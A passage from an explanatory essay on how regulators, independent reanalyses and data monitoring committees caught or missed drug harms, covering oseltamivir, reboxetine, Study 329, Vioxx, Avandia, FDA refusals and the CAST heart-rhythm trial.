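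The main dispute was over which patients to count. The Cochrane team counted everyone the trials had randomised, including people who turned out to have some other infection. This resembles ordinary practice, in which doctors often prescribe oseltamivir without a test. A later meta-analysis, which Roche funded through an unrestricted grant, also looked separately at patients with laboratory-confirmed flu. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* recounts that it found the drug shortened their illness by about a day and did nothing for the others. The two results are compatible, since a benefit limited to patients with flu will look smaller when averaged over everyone. The lack of benefit in patients without flu counts against the Cochrane team's further claim that oseltamivir has no specific antiviral effect.

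The BMJ had put the Roche reports online, so other researchers could study hospital admissions again without relying on either camp. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, a 2023 meta-analysis, used those reports and counted only patients with confirmed flu, the group most likely to benefit. It still found no significant reduction in admissions (risk ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.47 to 1.27). Few patients in these trials went to hospital, so a modest benefit remains possible.

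### Reboxetine

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) assesses drugs for the public health insurance system. When it assessed the antidepressant reboxetine, the sponsor, Pfizer, did not supply all its trials. In 2009 IQWiG said in a preliminary report that it could find no proven benefit because Pfizer had withheld so much data. Pfizer then handed over most of it.

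Dirk Eyding and colleagues published the results in The BMJ in 2010. They analyzed 13 trials with 4,098 patients, and data on 74% of those patients had never been published. With the full data, patients on reboxetine were not significantly more likely to recover than those on placebo (odds ratio 1.17, confidence interval 0.91 to 1.51, where 1 means no difference). Patients on reboxetine were less likely to recover than those on more widely used antidepressants such as fluoxetine (0.80, 0.67 to 0.96), and more likely than those on placebo to stop treatment because of side effects. The published trials had overstated the benefit over placebo by up to 115%.

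IQWiG had influence that the Cochrane team lacked, because its assessment affected whether German insurers would pay for reboxetine. They later stopped paying for it. The UK regulator reviewed the evidence in 2011 and concluded instead that the benefits still outweighed the risks and that the drug worked in severe depression. Reboxetine stayed on the UK market.

### Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran Study 329 between 1994 and 1998. The eight-week trial compared the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, with placebo and an older drug, imipramine, in 275 adolescents. Martin Keller and colleagues reported in a 2001 journal article that paroxetine was effective and well tolerated. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for suppressing and misreporting trial data on children. GSK settled, promised to make its trial data accessible, and posted the clinical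 study report on Study 329 on its website.

In 2013 a group co-founded by Peter Doshi, a BMJ editor, began asking sponsors to correct misreported trials and inviting outside researchers to do so if the sponsors would not. GSK replied that the 2001 article on Study 329 reflected the investigators' honest views and was not misleading. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues then reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* (2015). GSK approved their analysis plan and, after negotiation, gave them the original case report forms.

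The forms came to about 77,000 pages, which the team could read only through a remote desktop. This was so slow that one person did the reading, with a colleague helping on unclear cases. They read 93 of the 275 forms, choosing those of patients who had dropped out and of eight others known to have become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing.

The team's efficacy calculations matched the sponsor's report exactly. Scores on a depression scale that runs from 0 to 52 fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The 1.6-point difference was not statistically significant, and the protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. None of the other outcomes named in the protocol showed a significant benefit either. The claim of efficacy rested on four outcomes that were not in the protocol. The sponsor's report attributed them to an analysis plan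 written about two months before anyone knew who had taken which drug, but GSK never provided the plan despite repeated requests.

Harms changed much more:

| | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events, 2001 article | 265 | 340 | 207 |
| Adverse events, sponsor's report | 338 | 493 | 277 |
| Adverse events, reanalysis | 481 | 552 | 330 |
| Suicidal or self-injuring patients, 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
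| Suicidal or self-injuring patients, sponsor's report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Suicidal or self-injuring patients, reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Part of the increase came from counting events that occurred while patients were coming off the drugs. Most of the rest came from classifying events differently. The sponsor had used its own dictionary to translate doctors' notes into standard terms, and had put suicidal behaviour under "emotional lability". Keller and colleagues also left out events that affected fewer than 5% of patients and grouped psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system".

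That grouping gave 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, a ratio of less than two to one. Headache and dizziness were about as common in both groups, with 54 events on paroxetine and 50 on placebo, and including them hid the difference in serious complaints. Without them, 61 events remain on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, a ratio of four to one.

The case report forms recorded 23 adverse events on paroxetine that were missing from the sponsor's listings. The listings missed a similar share of events on placebo (13%, against 14% on paroxetine), so these omissions alone did little to favour the drug. The team mainly read the forms of patients who had dropped out, so the percentages may not hold for other patients.

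Other readers could reasonably code some of these events differently, as Le Noury and colleagues acknowledged for three of the patients they classed as suicidal or self-injuring. They ran no statistical tests on harms. Two of them had worked for people suing GSK, David Healy as an expert witness and Jon Jureidini as a paid analyst for a law firm. They coded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, which was a partial safeguard, and published their data so others could check the coding.

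The journal kept the 2001 article on the record without any warning for 24 years. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil charges, including that it unlawfully promoted paroxetine for adolescents and helped publish a misleading article. The article's authors have denied that a ghostwriter wrote it. The journal added an expression of concern in September 2025, soon after a lawyer, George Murgatroyd, sued its owner and publisher, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). Doshi complained that the notice did not specify the concerns. In March 2026 a judge dismissed the suit because Murgatroyd lacked standing. The journal's review was still open the following month, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

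### How far the cases can be generalised

Researchers picked these drugs because something already looked wrong. The Cochrane team knew that eight of ten trials were unpublished, IQWiG knew that Pfizer was holding data back, and critics had been attacking the Study 329 article for years. Finding serious problems in three suspicious files therefore doesn't show how often they occur in typical ones. Estimating that would require drawing trial reports at random and reanalysing each under a plan fixed in advance. EMA now publishes enough reports to draw such a sample, but independent teams have seldom reanalysed even single trials.

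Le Noury and colleagues cite a comparison of journal articles with sponsors' trial summaries for 142 studies of six psychiatric drugs. The articles left out 94 of the 151 deaths and 8 of the 15 suicides reported in the summaries. The comparison covers far more trials than the reanalysis of Study 329, but only in psychiatry.

The cases help show which documents expose which errors. Anyone with the protocol and the sponsor's report could have seen that paroxetine failed on its planned outcomes, and EMA now publishes both for new drugs. The misfiled suicidal events were harder to find. The team worked mainly from an appendix that listed each patient's adverse events in the doctor's own words, and that appendix is not one of the three that Policy 0070 covers. A team that relied on EMA's website could catch a switched outcome in a new drug's trial, but would struggle to recode the trial's harms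 in the same way.

In these cases, regulators did better than journals, at least on efficacy in the United States. The FDA never approved paroxetine for adolescents and had refused to approve reboxetine. Its label for oseltamivir warned that trials had not shown the drug to prevent serious bacterial infections after flu. Regulators had less of an advantage on harms, because a reviewer who relied on the sponsor's summary tables for Study 329 would also have found the suicidal adolescents listed under "emotional lability."

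## Drug harms missed or caught by confidential review

Regulators can miss harms because events are misfiled, as in Study 329. They can also miss them because nobody collected the data that would reveal the harm, because the sponsor withheld or slanted the data, or because the regulator had the data and did too little. Wider access to files helps when a sponsor is withholding data, but not when every trial was too small to detect the harm.

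### What small trials cannot detect

Suppose a sponsor gives a new drug to 3,000 people and none develops liver failure. If the drug causes liver failure in a fraction *p* of patients, each patient has a 1 − *p* chance of escaping it, and the chance that all 3,000 do is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Statisticians take the largest plausible *p* to be the one that makes this chance 5%. In this trial, that *p* is about 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. For *n* patients it is about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

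Finding no liver failure in 3,000 trial patients is compatible with as many as 2,000 cases if two million people later take the drug. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the trials have only a 26% chance of including even one case.

Many applications rest on fewer patients than this. For drugs taken long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening, FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends testing on 1,500 people, with at least 300 taking the drug for six months and 100 for a year. By the rule of three, a harm that doesn't appear among 1,500 people could still affect 1 in 500. A harm that takes a year of treatment to appear could still affect 3 in 100 if none of the 100 people treated that long had it. The same arithmetic applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, so the trials may provide very little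 information about, for example, patients over 80. The FDA's guidance acknowledges that some risks will become apparent only after approval, even with rigorous testing.

Harms that are already common in the population are harder to detect for a different reason. Patients have heart attacks without the drug too, so reviewers have to compare rates instead of looking for a first case. Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack in a year and a drug raises this to 1.5%. A one-year trial would need about 7,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If a million people took the drug, it would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks a year, and a doctor treating one of those patients would have no particular reason to suspect it.

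### Vioxx

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, caused this kind of common harm. Older arthritis painkillers such as naproxen can cause stomach bleeding, and Merck hoped Vioxx would relieve pain with less bleeding. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999.

The epidemiologist Bruce Psaty testified at a 2004 Senate hearing (Senate Finance Committee, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx*, 2005) that Merck scientists had expected since 1996 to see more heart disease on Vioxx than on an aspirin-like drug. By 1998 they knew that Vioxx disabled one of the blood vessels' defences against clots. An FDA medical officer noticed that heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events were more frequent on Vioxx than on placebo in six-week trials. But only 371 patients had taken 12.5 mg daily for a year or more, and 381 had taken 25 mg for that long. Psaty considered these trials inadequate for measuring the effect on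 heart attacks, so the main problem at this stage was missing data.

Merck then ran a much larger trial, VIGOR, to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach. It randomised 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or to 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose approved for osteoarthritis. Vioxx halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. The overall risk of serious clotting events was 2.4 times as high on Vioxx (confidence interval 1.4 to 4.0).

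Psaty calculated that 1,000 patients like those in VIGOR would have 24 fewer stomach problems, about eight of them serious, and six more heart attacks over a year on Vioxx. Patients usually recover fully from the stomach problems, while about a quarter of heart attacks are fatal. The balance was probably worse in ordinary use, because VIGOR excluded patients with recently diagnosed heart disease, and in one later study 42% of Vioxx users had a history of major cardiovascular disease.

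VIGOR's data monitoring committee, which saw the results by treatment group, noticed the imbalance in late 1999. It let the trial finish and asked Merck to plan an analysis of the heart data.

The November 2000 article in *The New England Journal of Medicine* gave doctors a less clear account. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) notes that the article reported the stomach results as the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but the heart attack results as the risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx. It said that naproxen patients had 0.2 times the risk of a heart attack, which sounds less alarming than saying that Vioxx patients had five times the risk. The article also left out three heart attacks among Vioxx patients that at least two of its Merck authors knew about. When the journal published an expression of concern in 2005, the Merck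 authors replied that the three cases did not change their conclusions.

### What the FDA knew about Vioxx

The FDA did not depend on the article, because Merck had sent it the VIGOR results in June 2000. The main difficulty was interpreting them. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the gap in heart attacks could mean that Vioxx caused them, that naproxen prevented them, or both. Merck favoured the explanation that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. But to explain a fivefold gap by itself, naproxen would have to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The trial had only 24 heart attacks, however, so the true gap could have been much smaller, and Merck's explanation could not be ruled out.

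Shari Targum, an FDA cardiologist, wrote in a memo on 1 February 2001 that no placebo-controlled trial supported the theory that naproxen protected the heart, and that naproxen would be the preferred drug on heart safety. A week later the agency took the matter to an advisory committee. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist on the committee, thought the data suggested that naproxen was at least partly protective, but also asked whether Vioxx was riskier than a placebo. The committee also had to say whether more studies were needed. One member said that "further studies are always warranted", and Berman criticises the committee for not pressing the FDA to require one.

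Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, later told PBS that there had been very little evidence for the naproxen theory. She said the agency did not know what had caused the gap, so it added the results and some precautions to the drug's label. The label changed in April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the trial, but it did not include a boxed warning, the most prominent kind. According to David Graham, an FDA safety official who testified at the Senate hearing, the new label had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

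The FDA's reviewers had found the problem and described it accurately, but the agency failed to respond adequately, partly because at the time it had to negotiate label changes with the sponsor. Congress did not give it the power to order safety changes to labels, or to require new trials of drugs already on sale, until 2007.

### The Alzheimer's trials

Merck was already running placebo-controlled trials to find out whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. These trials could have shown whether the drug itself was dangerous. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) used documents from lawsuits to compare Merck's internal count of deaths in two of the trials with the count it sent to the FDA three months later.

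| | Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol 091, deaths on Vioxx | 13 | 14 |
| Protocol 091, deaths on placebo | 3 | 8 |
| Protocol 078, deaths on Vioxx | 21 | 15 |
| Protocol 078, deaths on placebo | 9 | 9 |
| Both trials, deaths on Vioxx | 34 | 29 |
| Both trials, deaths on placebo | 12 | 17 |

The internal intention-to-treat analysis counted deaths among all randomised patients, including those who had stopped taking their pills. It found that patients on Vioxx died at three times the rate of those on placebo (confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77). The report to the FDA used different rules for the two trials. For protocol 078, it counted deaths only up to 14 days after a patient's last dose, which left six fewer deaths on Vioxx. For protocol 091, it also counted deaths in the three months after the trial ended, which added five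 deaths on placebo and one on Vioxx. The report concluded that the deaths did not point to a specific increased risk.

FDA staff were suspicious anyway. In December 2001 they wrote to Merck about the excess deaths in protocol 091 and asked whether the monitoring board and ethics committees for protocol 078 knew about them. Merck replied that the differences were small and most consistent with chance, that protocol 078 had no monitoring board, and that the company had not told the ethics committees.

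The trial continued for about two more years, during which another 20 patients on Vioxx and 12 on placebo died. Merck sent the FDA its intention-to-treat figures in 2003, without detailed analysis. Kronmal had worked for a lawyer suing Merck, which is a reason to be cautious about the paper's own calculations, but the April 2001 figures came from Merck's statistician.

The FDA's letter was a partial success for confidential review. Its staff found a warning sign in figures that understated the problem. But Merck had chosen which deaths to count, and the staff accepted a reply that the company's unsubmitted analysis contradicted.

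### Withdrawal and the dispute over deaths

The evidence that ended sales of Vioxx came from APPROVe, which tested the drug for another use, preventing colon polyps from coming back. According to the cardiologists Karha and Topol, the trial enrolled 2,600 people without known heart disease and assigned them to 25 mg of Vioxx a day or a placebo for three years. Patients on Vioxx had twice the risk of a heart attack or stroke, and this time nobody could attribute the difference to naproxen. Nissen (2006) recounts in *ADAPT* that APPROVe's monitoring board recommended stopping the trial. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004.

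At the FDA, Graham had worked with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente for nearly three years to compare patients on Vioxx with patients on a rival drug, Celebrex. He had concluded that doctors should not prescribe high-dose Vioxx. He told the senators that managers pressed him to change this conclusion, and that eight days before the withdrawal one of them called the study a "scientific rumor". He blamed a conflict of interest, since the office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later.

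Estimates of how many people Vioxx harmed differ widely. Graham's first figure, based on the Kaiser data, was nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Applying the higher risks from VIGOR and APPROVe, he got 88,000 to 139,000, and thought 30% to 40% of these patients had probably died, or roughly 26,000 to 56,000 people. Eric Topol put the number of cases at 160,000. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 100,000 heart attacks but only about 10,000 deaths.

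*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* suggests that there may have been 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes among rofecoxib users worldwide. This estimate applies the 16 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 patients in APPROVe to 80 million users. It is probably too high, because patients in APPROVe were supposed to take the drug for three years, while many others took it briefly for acute pain.

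These estimates are all calculations rather than counts. Each multiplies an extra risk by a number of users, and the result depends on the users' doses, how long they took the drug and how likely they were to have a heart attack without it. The estimates support the conclusion that Vioxx injured tens of thousands of Americans, but not a precise number of deaths.

### Avandia

The diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which GSK sold as Avandia, is a harder case because the suspected harm may not have been real. The FDA approved it in 1999 for lowering blood sugar, without a trial large enough to measure its effect on heart attacks. *Thiazolidinediones* reports that several early trials had shown more heart problems on the drug than on placebo, and that in 2000 the European regulator asked for a long-term study, which became the RECORD trial.

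GSK later pooled its own trials, found about 31% more events caused by poor blood flow to the heart, and gave the analysis to the FDA in August 2006. The agency started its own analysis but did not issue a public warning until 21 May 2007, the day that Nissen and a statistician, Kathy Wolski, published theirs. They had found many of their trials in an online register that GSK set up after settling the New York lawsuit over paroxetine.

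Nissen and Wolski combined 42 trials with 27,847 patients and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone (odds ratio 1.43, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). The odds of death from cardiovascular causes were 64% higher (1.64, 0.98 to 2.74), though this result was not quite statistically significant. Two months later an FDA advisory committee voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased the risk of heart problems, but it stayed on sale.

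Nissen and Wolski's calculation rested on only 158 heart attacks. They compared patients only with others in the same trial, which is the correct approach because trials with few heart attacks tended to put a larger share of their patients on rosiglitazone. For the same reason, simply adding up the groups is misleading, and it gives a slightly lower heart attack rate on rosiglitazone (0.55%) than in the comparison groups (0.59%). But with so few heart attacks, the result of the within-trial comparison depends on technical choices, such as how to handle trials in which nobody had one.

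A related set of 54 trials that the FDA considered in 2010 had the same weakness. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* notes that 15 of them recorded no major cardiovascular event in any group and another 21 recorded events in only one group. In two-thirds of the trials, comparison patients dropped out at a higher rate than rosiglitazone patients. If researchers stopped recording events when patients left, they had more time to see heart attacks among the rosiglitazone patients.

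Researchers disagreed about how much such problems mattered. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant after some arguably better corrections. Sonal Singh and Yoon Loke, who had found a similar increase in four longer trials, argued from Friedrich's reanalysis in *Rosiglitazone* that the estimated risk was much the same whichever method one used. Both points can be true, since a method can widen the uncertainty around an estimate without changing the estimate itself.

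The RECORD trial, published in 2009, was meant to settle whether rosiglitazone harmed the heart. It compared the drug with standard diabetes drugs in 4,447 patients and found more heart failure but no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths or illness. But patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug. In 2010, an FDA reviewer who read a sample of the case report forms said that the trial had not counted some heart problems, mostly in patients on rosiglitazone. Later that year, European regulators suspended the drug and the FDA severely restricted it.

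The FDA then asked for an independent team at Duke University to rejudge the RECORD cases. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that the Duke team confirmed the original findings. In November 2013 the FDA announced that it would lift most of the restrictions. The Duke review answered the complaint about biased judging, but it could not recover events that nobody had written down.

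The FDA knew of a possible risk about nine months before the public did. It might defend the delay on the grounds that the finding was uncertain, and the later reversal supports that view. But doctors could have used the warning, because other diabetes drugs were available and their patients were already at high risk of heart disease.

### The 2008 rule for diabetes drugs

Graham had complained to the Senate that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it wasn't. Under that standard, a small trial that finds no significant increase in heart attacks counts in the drug's favour, even if it could easily have missed a doubling. After the dispute over Avandia, the FDA reversed the burden of proof for diabetes drugs with December 2008 guidance that asked sponsors to rule out a set level of harm.

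The guidance set limits on the combined rate of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes on the new drug, divided by the rate in the comparison group. Before approval, the upper end of this ratio's 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8, to rule out an 80% increase in risk. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the sponsor generally had to run another trial after approval to show it was below 1.3.

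The heart attack results for rosiglitazone show how the test differs from ordinary significance testing. The upper end of Nissen and Wolski's interval was 1.98, above both limits. RECORD's estimate was 1.14, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.63. That increase is not statistically significant, but the result would meet only the 1.8 limit because the interval doesn't rule out a 60% increase in risk.

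A trial needs many events to produce a narrow confidence interval. If a drug has no effect on the heart and the trial has two equal groups, the number of events needed for a 90% chance of passing is about 42 divided by the square of the natural logarithm of the limit. That is roughly 120 events for a limit of 1.8 and 610 for 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, the sponsor needs about 6,000 patient-years of follow-up for the first limit and 30,000 for the second, many times what the FDA's usual recommendation of 1,500 patients would provide.

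Sponsors' trials under the rule found that several new diabetes drugs prevented heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths. By 2020 none had found an increase in heart attacks or strokes, and the FDA proposed replacing the fixed limits with broader safety requirements. The rule produced evidence that ordinary review would not have, but it required very large trials and worked only because regulators already knew which harm to look for.

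### Warnings after approval

Vioxx and Avandia are famous because things went wrong, so they can't show how often regulators miss harms. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third (32%) later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning or a public safety communication from the FDA. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports 123 events: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. Half of the first events came more than 4.2 years after approval.

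Events were more frequent for biologics, psychiatric drugs, drugs with accelerated approval and drugs approved close to the FDA's review deadline. The higher rate for accelerated approval is unsurprising, since the FDA approves those drugs on earlier and less complete evidence.

The 32% is not the FDA's error rate. According to The Hospitalist, most of the main trials behind approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, so reviewers often had no way to see the harm. In other cases the FDA may have known about a risk and strengthened the warning once it could measure the risk better. A warning can also turn out to be wrong or exaggerated, and an agency that watches its drugs closely will issue more warnings. The other two-thirds of the drugs may have harms that nobody has noticed yet. Separating the FDA's errors from harms reviewers could not have seen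 would require checking whether each application already contained the evidence.

### Applications the FDA refused

The FDA also turns down many drugs. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) examined 302 applications for new drugs first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA refused 151 of them at first review. By mid-2013 it had approved 71 of these after resubmission, and the other 80 remained unapproved.

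Of the 151 refusals, 48 involved problems with efficacy alone, 39 with safety alone and 41 with both. The remaining 23 were due to manufacturing or labelling problems. In 11 cases, more patients had died on the new drug than on the comparison treatment, and the FDA had approved none of those drugs by the end of the study. Another 20 drugs had beaten a placebo but seemed less effective than existing treatments. Of the drugs in the study that the FDA approved, sponsors had withdrawn only one for safety reasons: valdecoxib, a painkiller of the same type as Vioxx.

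These figures suggest that review stops some dangerous drugs, but not how many. Most refusals meant that the evidence was inadequate, not that the drug had been shown to be harmful. Some of the 11 differences in deaths may have been due to chance. Refusals also delayed drugs that could have helped some patients, since the 71 drugs that eventually won approval did so a median of 435 days after their first rejection. Sacks and several colleagues worked at the FDA and classified the reasons for refusal from the agency's own letters, so the study can't establish whether the refusals were right.

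In 2024 the FDA refused an application from Lykos Therapeutics to use MDMA, the drug known as ecstasy, with psychotherapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. Both Phase 3 trials had been published in a leading journal and reported large benefits. FDA reviewers pointed out that nearly all the patients on MDMA could tell they had received it, so their expectations may have improved their scores. The reviewers also found that the trials had not systematically recorded effects such as euphoria, which the sponsor regarded as favourable but the agency needed to judge the risk of abuse. An advisory committee voted 10 to 1 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks, and the FDA asked for another Phase 3 trial. Confidential review deserves only part of the credit, because outside critics had raised several of the same problems and the journal articles had disclosed how many patients guessed their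 treatment.

When the FDA refuses a drug, few Americans take it, so nobody can observe the injuries it would have caused. The closest comparison is with drugs that another regulator approved. Europe authorised the weight-loss drug rimonabant in 2006. In June 2007 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 0 against it because of depression and suicidal thoughts among patients in the trials, and the sponsor withdrew its US application. In October 2008 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending European sales after concluding that rimonabant roughly doubled the risk of psychiatric disorders.

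The FDA's reading of the rimonabant trials proved right, but estimating how many Americans it protected would require guessing how many would have taken the drug, for how long and with what history of depression. Estimates for Vioxx vary widely because they depend on similar guesses, even though millions of people took that drug.

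## Independent committees that monitor unpublished trial data

Regulators judge a drug after its trials have ended, but a dangerous drug can injure patients while a trial is still running. In a blinded trial, the patients, their doctors and the sponsor do not know who is taking what, so they cannot compare the groups. A data monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts, sees the accumulating results by treatment group and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. For months or years, its members may be the only people who know whether the drug seems to be helping or harming patients.

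Advisers to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed such committees in 1967, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). They reasoned that someone had to watch for harm, but that the people who had designed a trial might not judge its early results objectively. Drug companies began using the committees in the 1990s. Not every trial has one. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on writing trial protocols, asks investigators to state whether they plan a committee and why.

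### How a committee works

The sponsor usually appoints the members, mostly doctors who specialise in the disease, plus a statistician who can analyse an unfinished trial. The FDA advises that members have no other role in the trial and, apart from their fee, no continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors. It also advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatment. This advice can exclude the best-informed specialists, who have often worked with the sponsor. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025), which publishes recommendations on running trials, would let people with minor past connections serve if they disclose them.

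The committee and the sponsor agree on a written charter, ideally before the first patient enrols. It sets out how often the committee meets, what data it sees, who may attend and what it can recommend. Agreeing early prevents either side from adjusting the rules to suit the results.

A separate statistician, who should have no part in running the trial, prepares the committee's reports. The sponsor can read the open part of each report, which gives pooled figures such as how many patients have enrolled or dropped out. The closed part gives deaths, side effects and outcomes for each group. The sponsor's staff may also attend the open session of the committee's meetings, but only the committee members and the statistician attend the closed session.

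Most reviews end with a one-line recommendation to continue the trial as designed. If the committee recommends a change, it gives the sponsor only the data needed to decide. The sponsor can refuse, but CTTI recommends that it then send its reasons and the committee's written recommendation to regulators and the trial's ethics boards, which can act on their own. After the trial, the FDA may ask for the committee's minutes and the datasets behind each interim analysis.

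### Why the sponsor does not see interim results

A sponsor sometimes has good reason to change a trial midway. Susan Ellenberg's *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (2012) gives the example of a trial that measures whether a drug improves heart failure. Another trial then reports that a similar drug prolongs life but does little for heart failure, and the sponsor wants to make survival the primary outcome. The change is a sensible response to outside news if nobody involved in the decision has seen the trial's own survival figures. If anyone has, the sponsor may be switching to an outcome on which it knows the drug is ahead.

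Doctors who know the early trend can also distort a trial by recruiting different patients or watching them differently, as the FDA pointed out in its draft *Guidance for Clinical Trial Sponsors* (2001).

Some committees receive only safety data and have to ask for data on benefit, and the request shows the sponsor that they are worried about safety. *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments*, from the statistical services company Cytel, recommends giving committees both kinds of data from the start.

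### Repeated looks and stopping boundaries

The more often a committee checks the results, the more chances it has to mistake luck for a benefit. Suppose a drug does nothing, and its committee looks at the data five times, at equal intervals, and declares success if the p-value is below 0.05 at any look. Each look on its own has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one across all five is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) that five independent looks would give, because each look includes all the data from the previous ones, so the results tend to agree.

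Statisticians correct for repeated looks at the data with a stopping boundary, which sets a stricter threshold for each look to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a widely used boundary in 1979 that requires very strong evidence at first and less as data accumulate.

| Look | Share of data collected | Chance of a false positive so far, using 0.05 at every look | p-value needed under the O'Brien-Fleming boundary |
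|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 8% | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 11% | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 13% | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 14% | 0.041 |

The correction makes it only slightly harder for the sponsor to show a significant result, because the threshold at the final look is still close to 0.05. With a single interim look, the difference is almost zero. *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis* describes a trial aimed at preventing premature births. The plan was for one look at the halfway point with a threshold of 0.0031, which left 0.0497 for the end.

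Other trials use a simpler rule based on the standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays by chance. A difference of two standard errors roughly corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. In CURE, a trial of the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the boundary was four standard errors in the first half of the trial and three in the second (Wittes 2022, *Interim Boundaries or Guidelines*). In *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART)*, a trial in stroke patients, the investigators suggested three throughout. They set no schedule of looks because the number of looks matters little under such a strict rule.

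Committees usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. They can also recommend stopping for futility, when the trial is unlikely to answer its question. In *Early Termination of Clinical Trials for Futility*, Ellenberg and Shaw give the example of ACTIV-4b, a trial of anti-clotting drugs in people with COVID-19 that had too few medical events to compare the groups.

Trials that stop early for benefit tend to overstate that benefit, because chance helps push their results past the statistical threshold for stopping. Some researchers therefore want fewer trials to stop early. According to Ellenberg's summary, others respond that the bias is small and correctable, and that it is hard to justify denying patients a proven life-saving treatment to measure its effect more precisely.

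### The heart-rhythm drugs

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic case of a committee catching a harm that regulators and doctors had missed. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die. The FDA had approved two drugs that suppress these beats, encainide and flecainide, for patients with serious rhythm disorders. Doctors also gave them to heart attack survivors with few or no symptoms, assuming that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. Maloney's editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs.

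The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of NIH, began CAST in 1987 to test the assumption with these two drugs and a third, moricizine. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the monitoring board met before the first patient enrolled and found that the investigators had planned to test only for benefit. The board made that test stricter and added a matching boundary for harm.

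In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the treatments labelled X and Y. Three of 576 patients on X had died suddenly, compared with 19 of 571 on Y. The board chose not to find out which treatment was the drug, because the trial was meant to study long-term use and only about 5% of the expected deaths had been recorded. It planned to meet again in six months.

The trial's coordinating centre kept monthly totals, and in late January 1989 it warned the NHLBI that the gap between the groups had widened. On 2 March the board learned that the group with more deaths was the one taking the drugs. It asked the centre to verify the treatment codes and search the trial sites for unreported deaths, and met in April to review the results. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 56 deaths among 730 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 assigned to their placebos,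 a relative risk of 2.5 (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The board recommended stopping both drugs, and the NHLBI warned the public within days.

As with Vioxx, doctors had little chance of noticing the harm in their own patients. The FDA had approved the drugs for their effect on heart rhythm, and it took a randomised trial to compare deaths.

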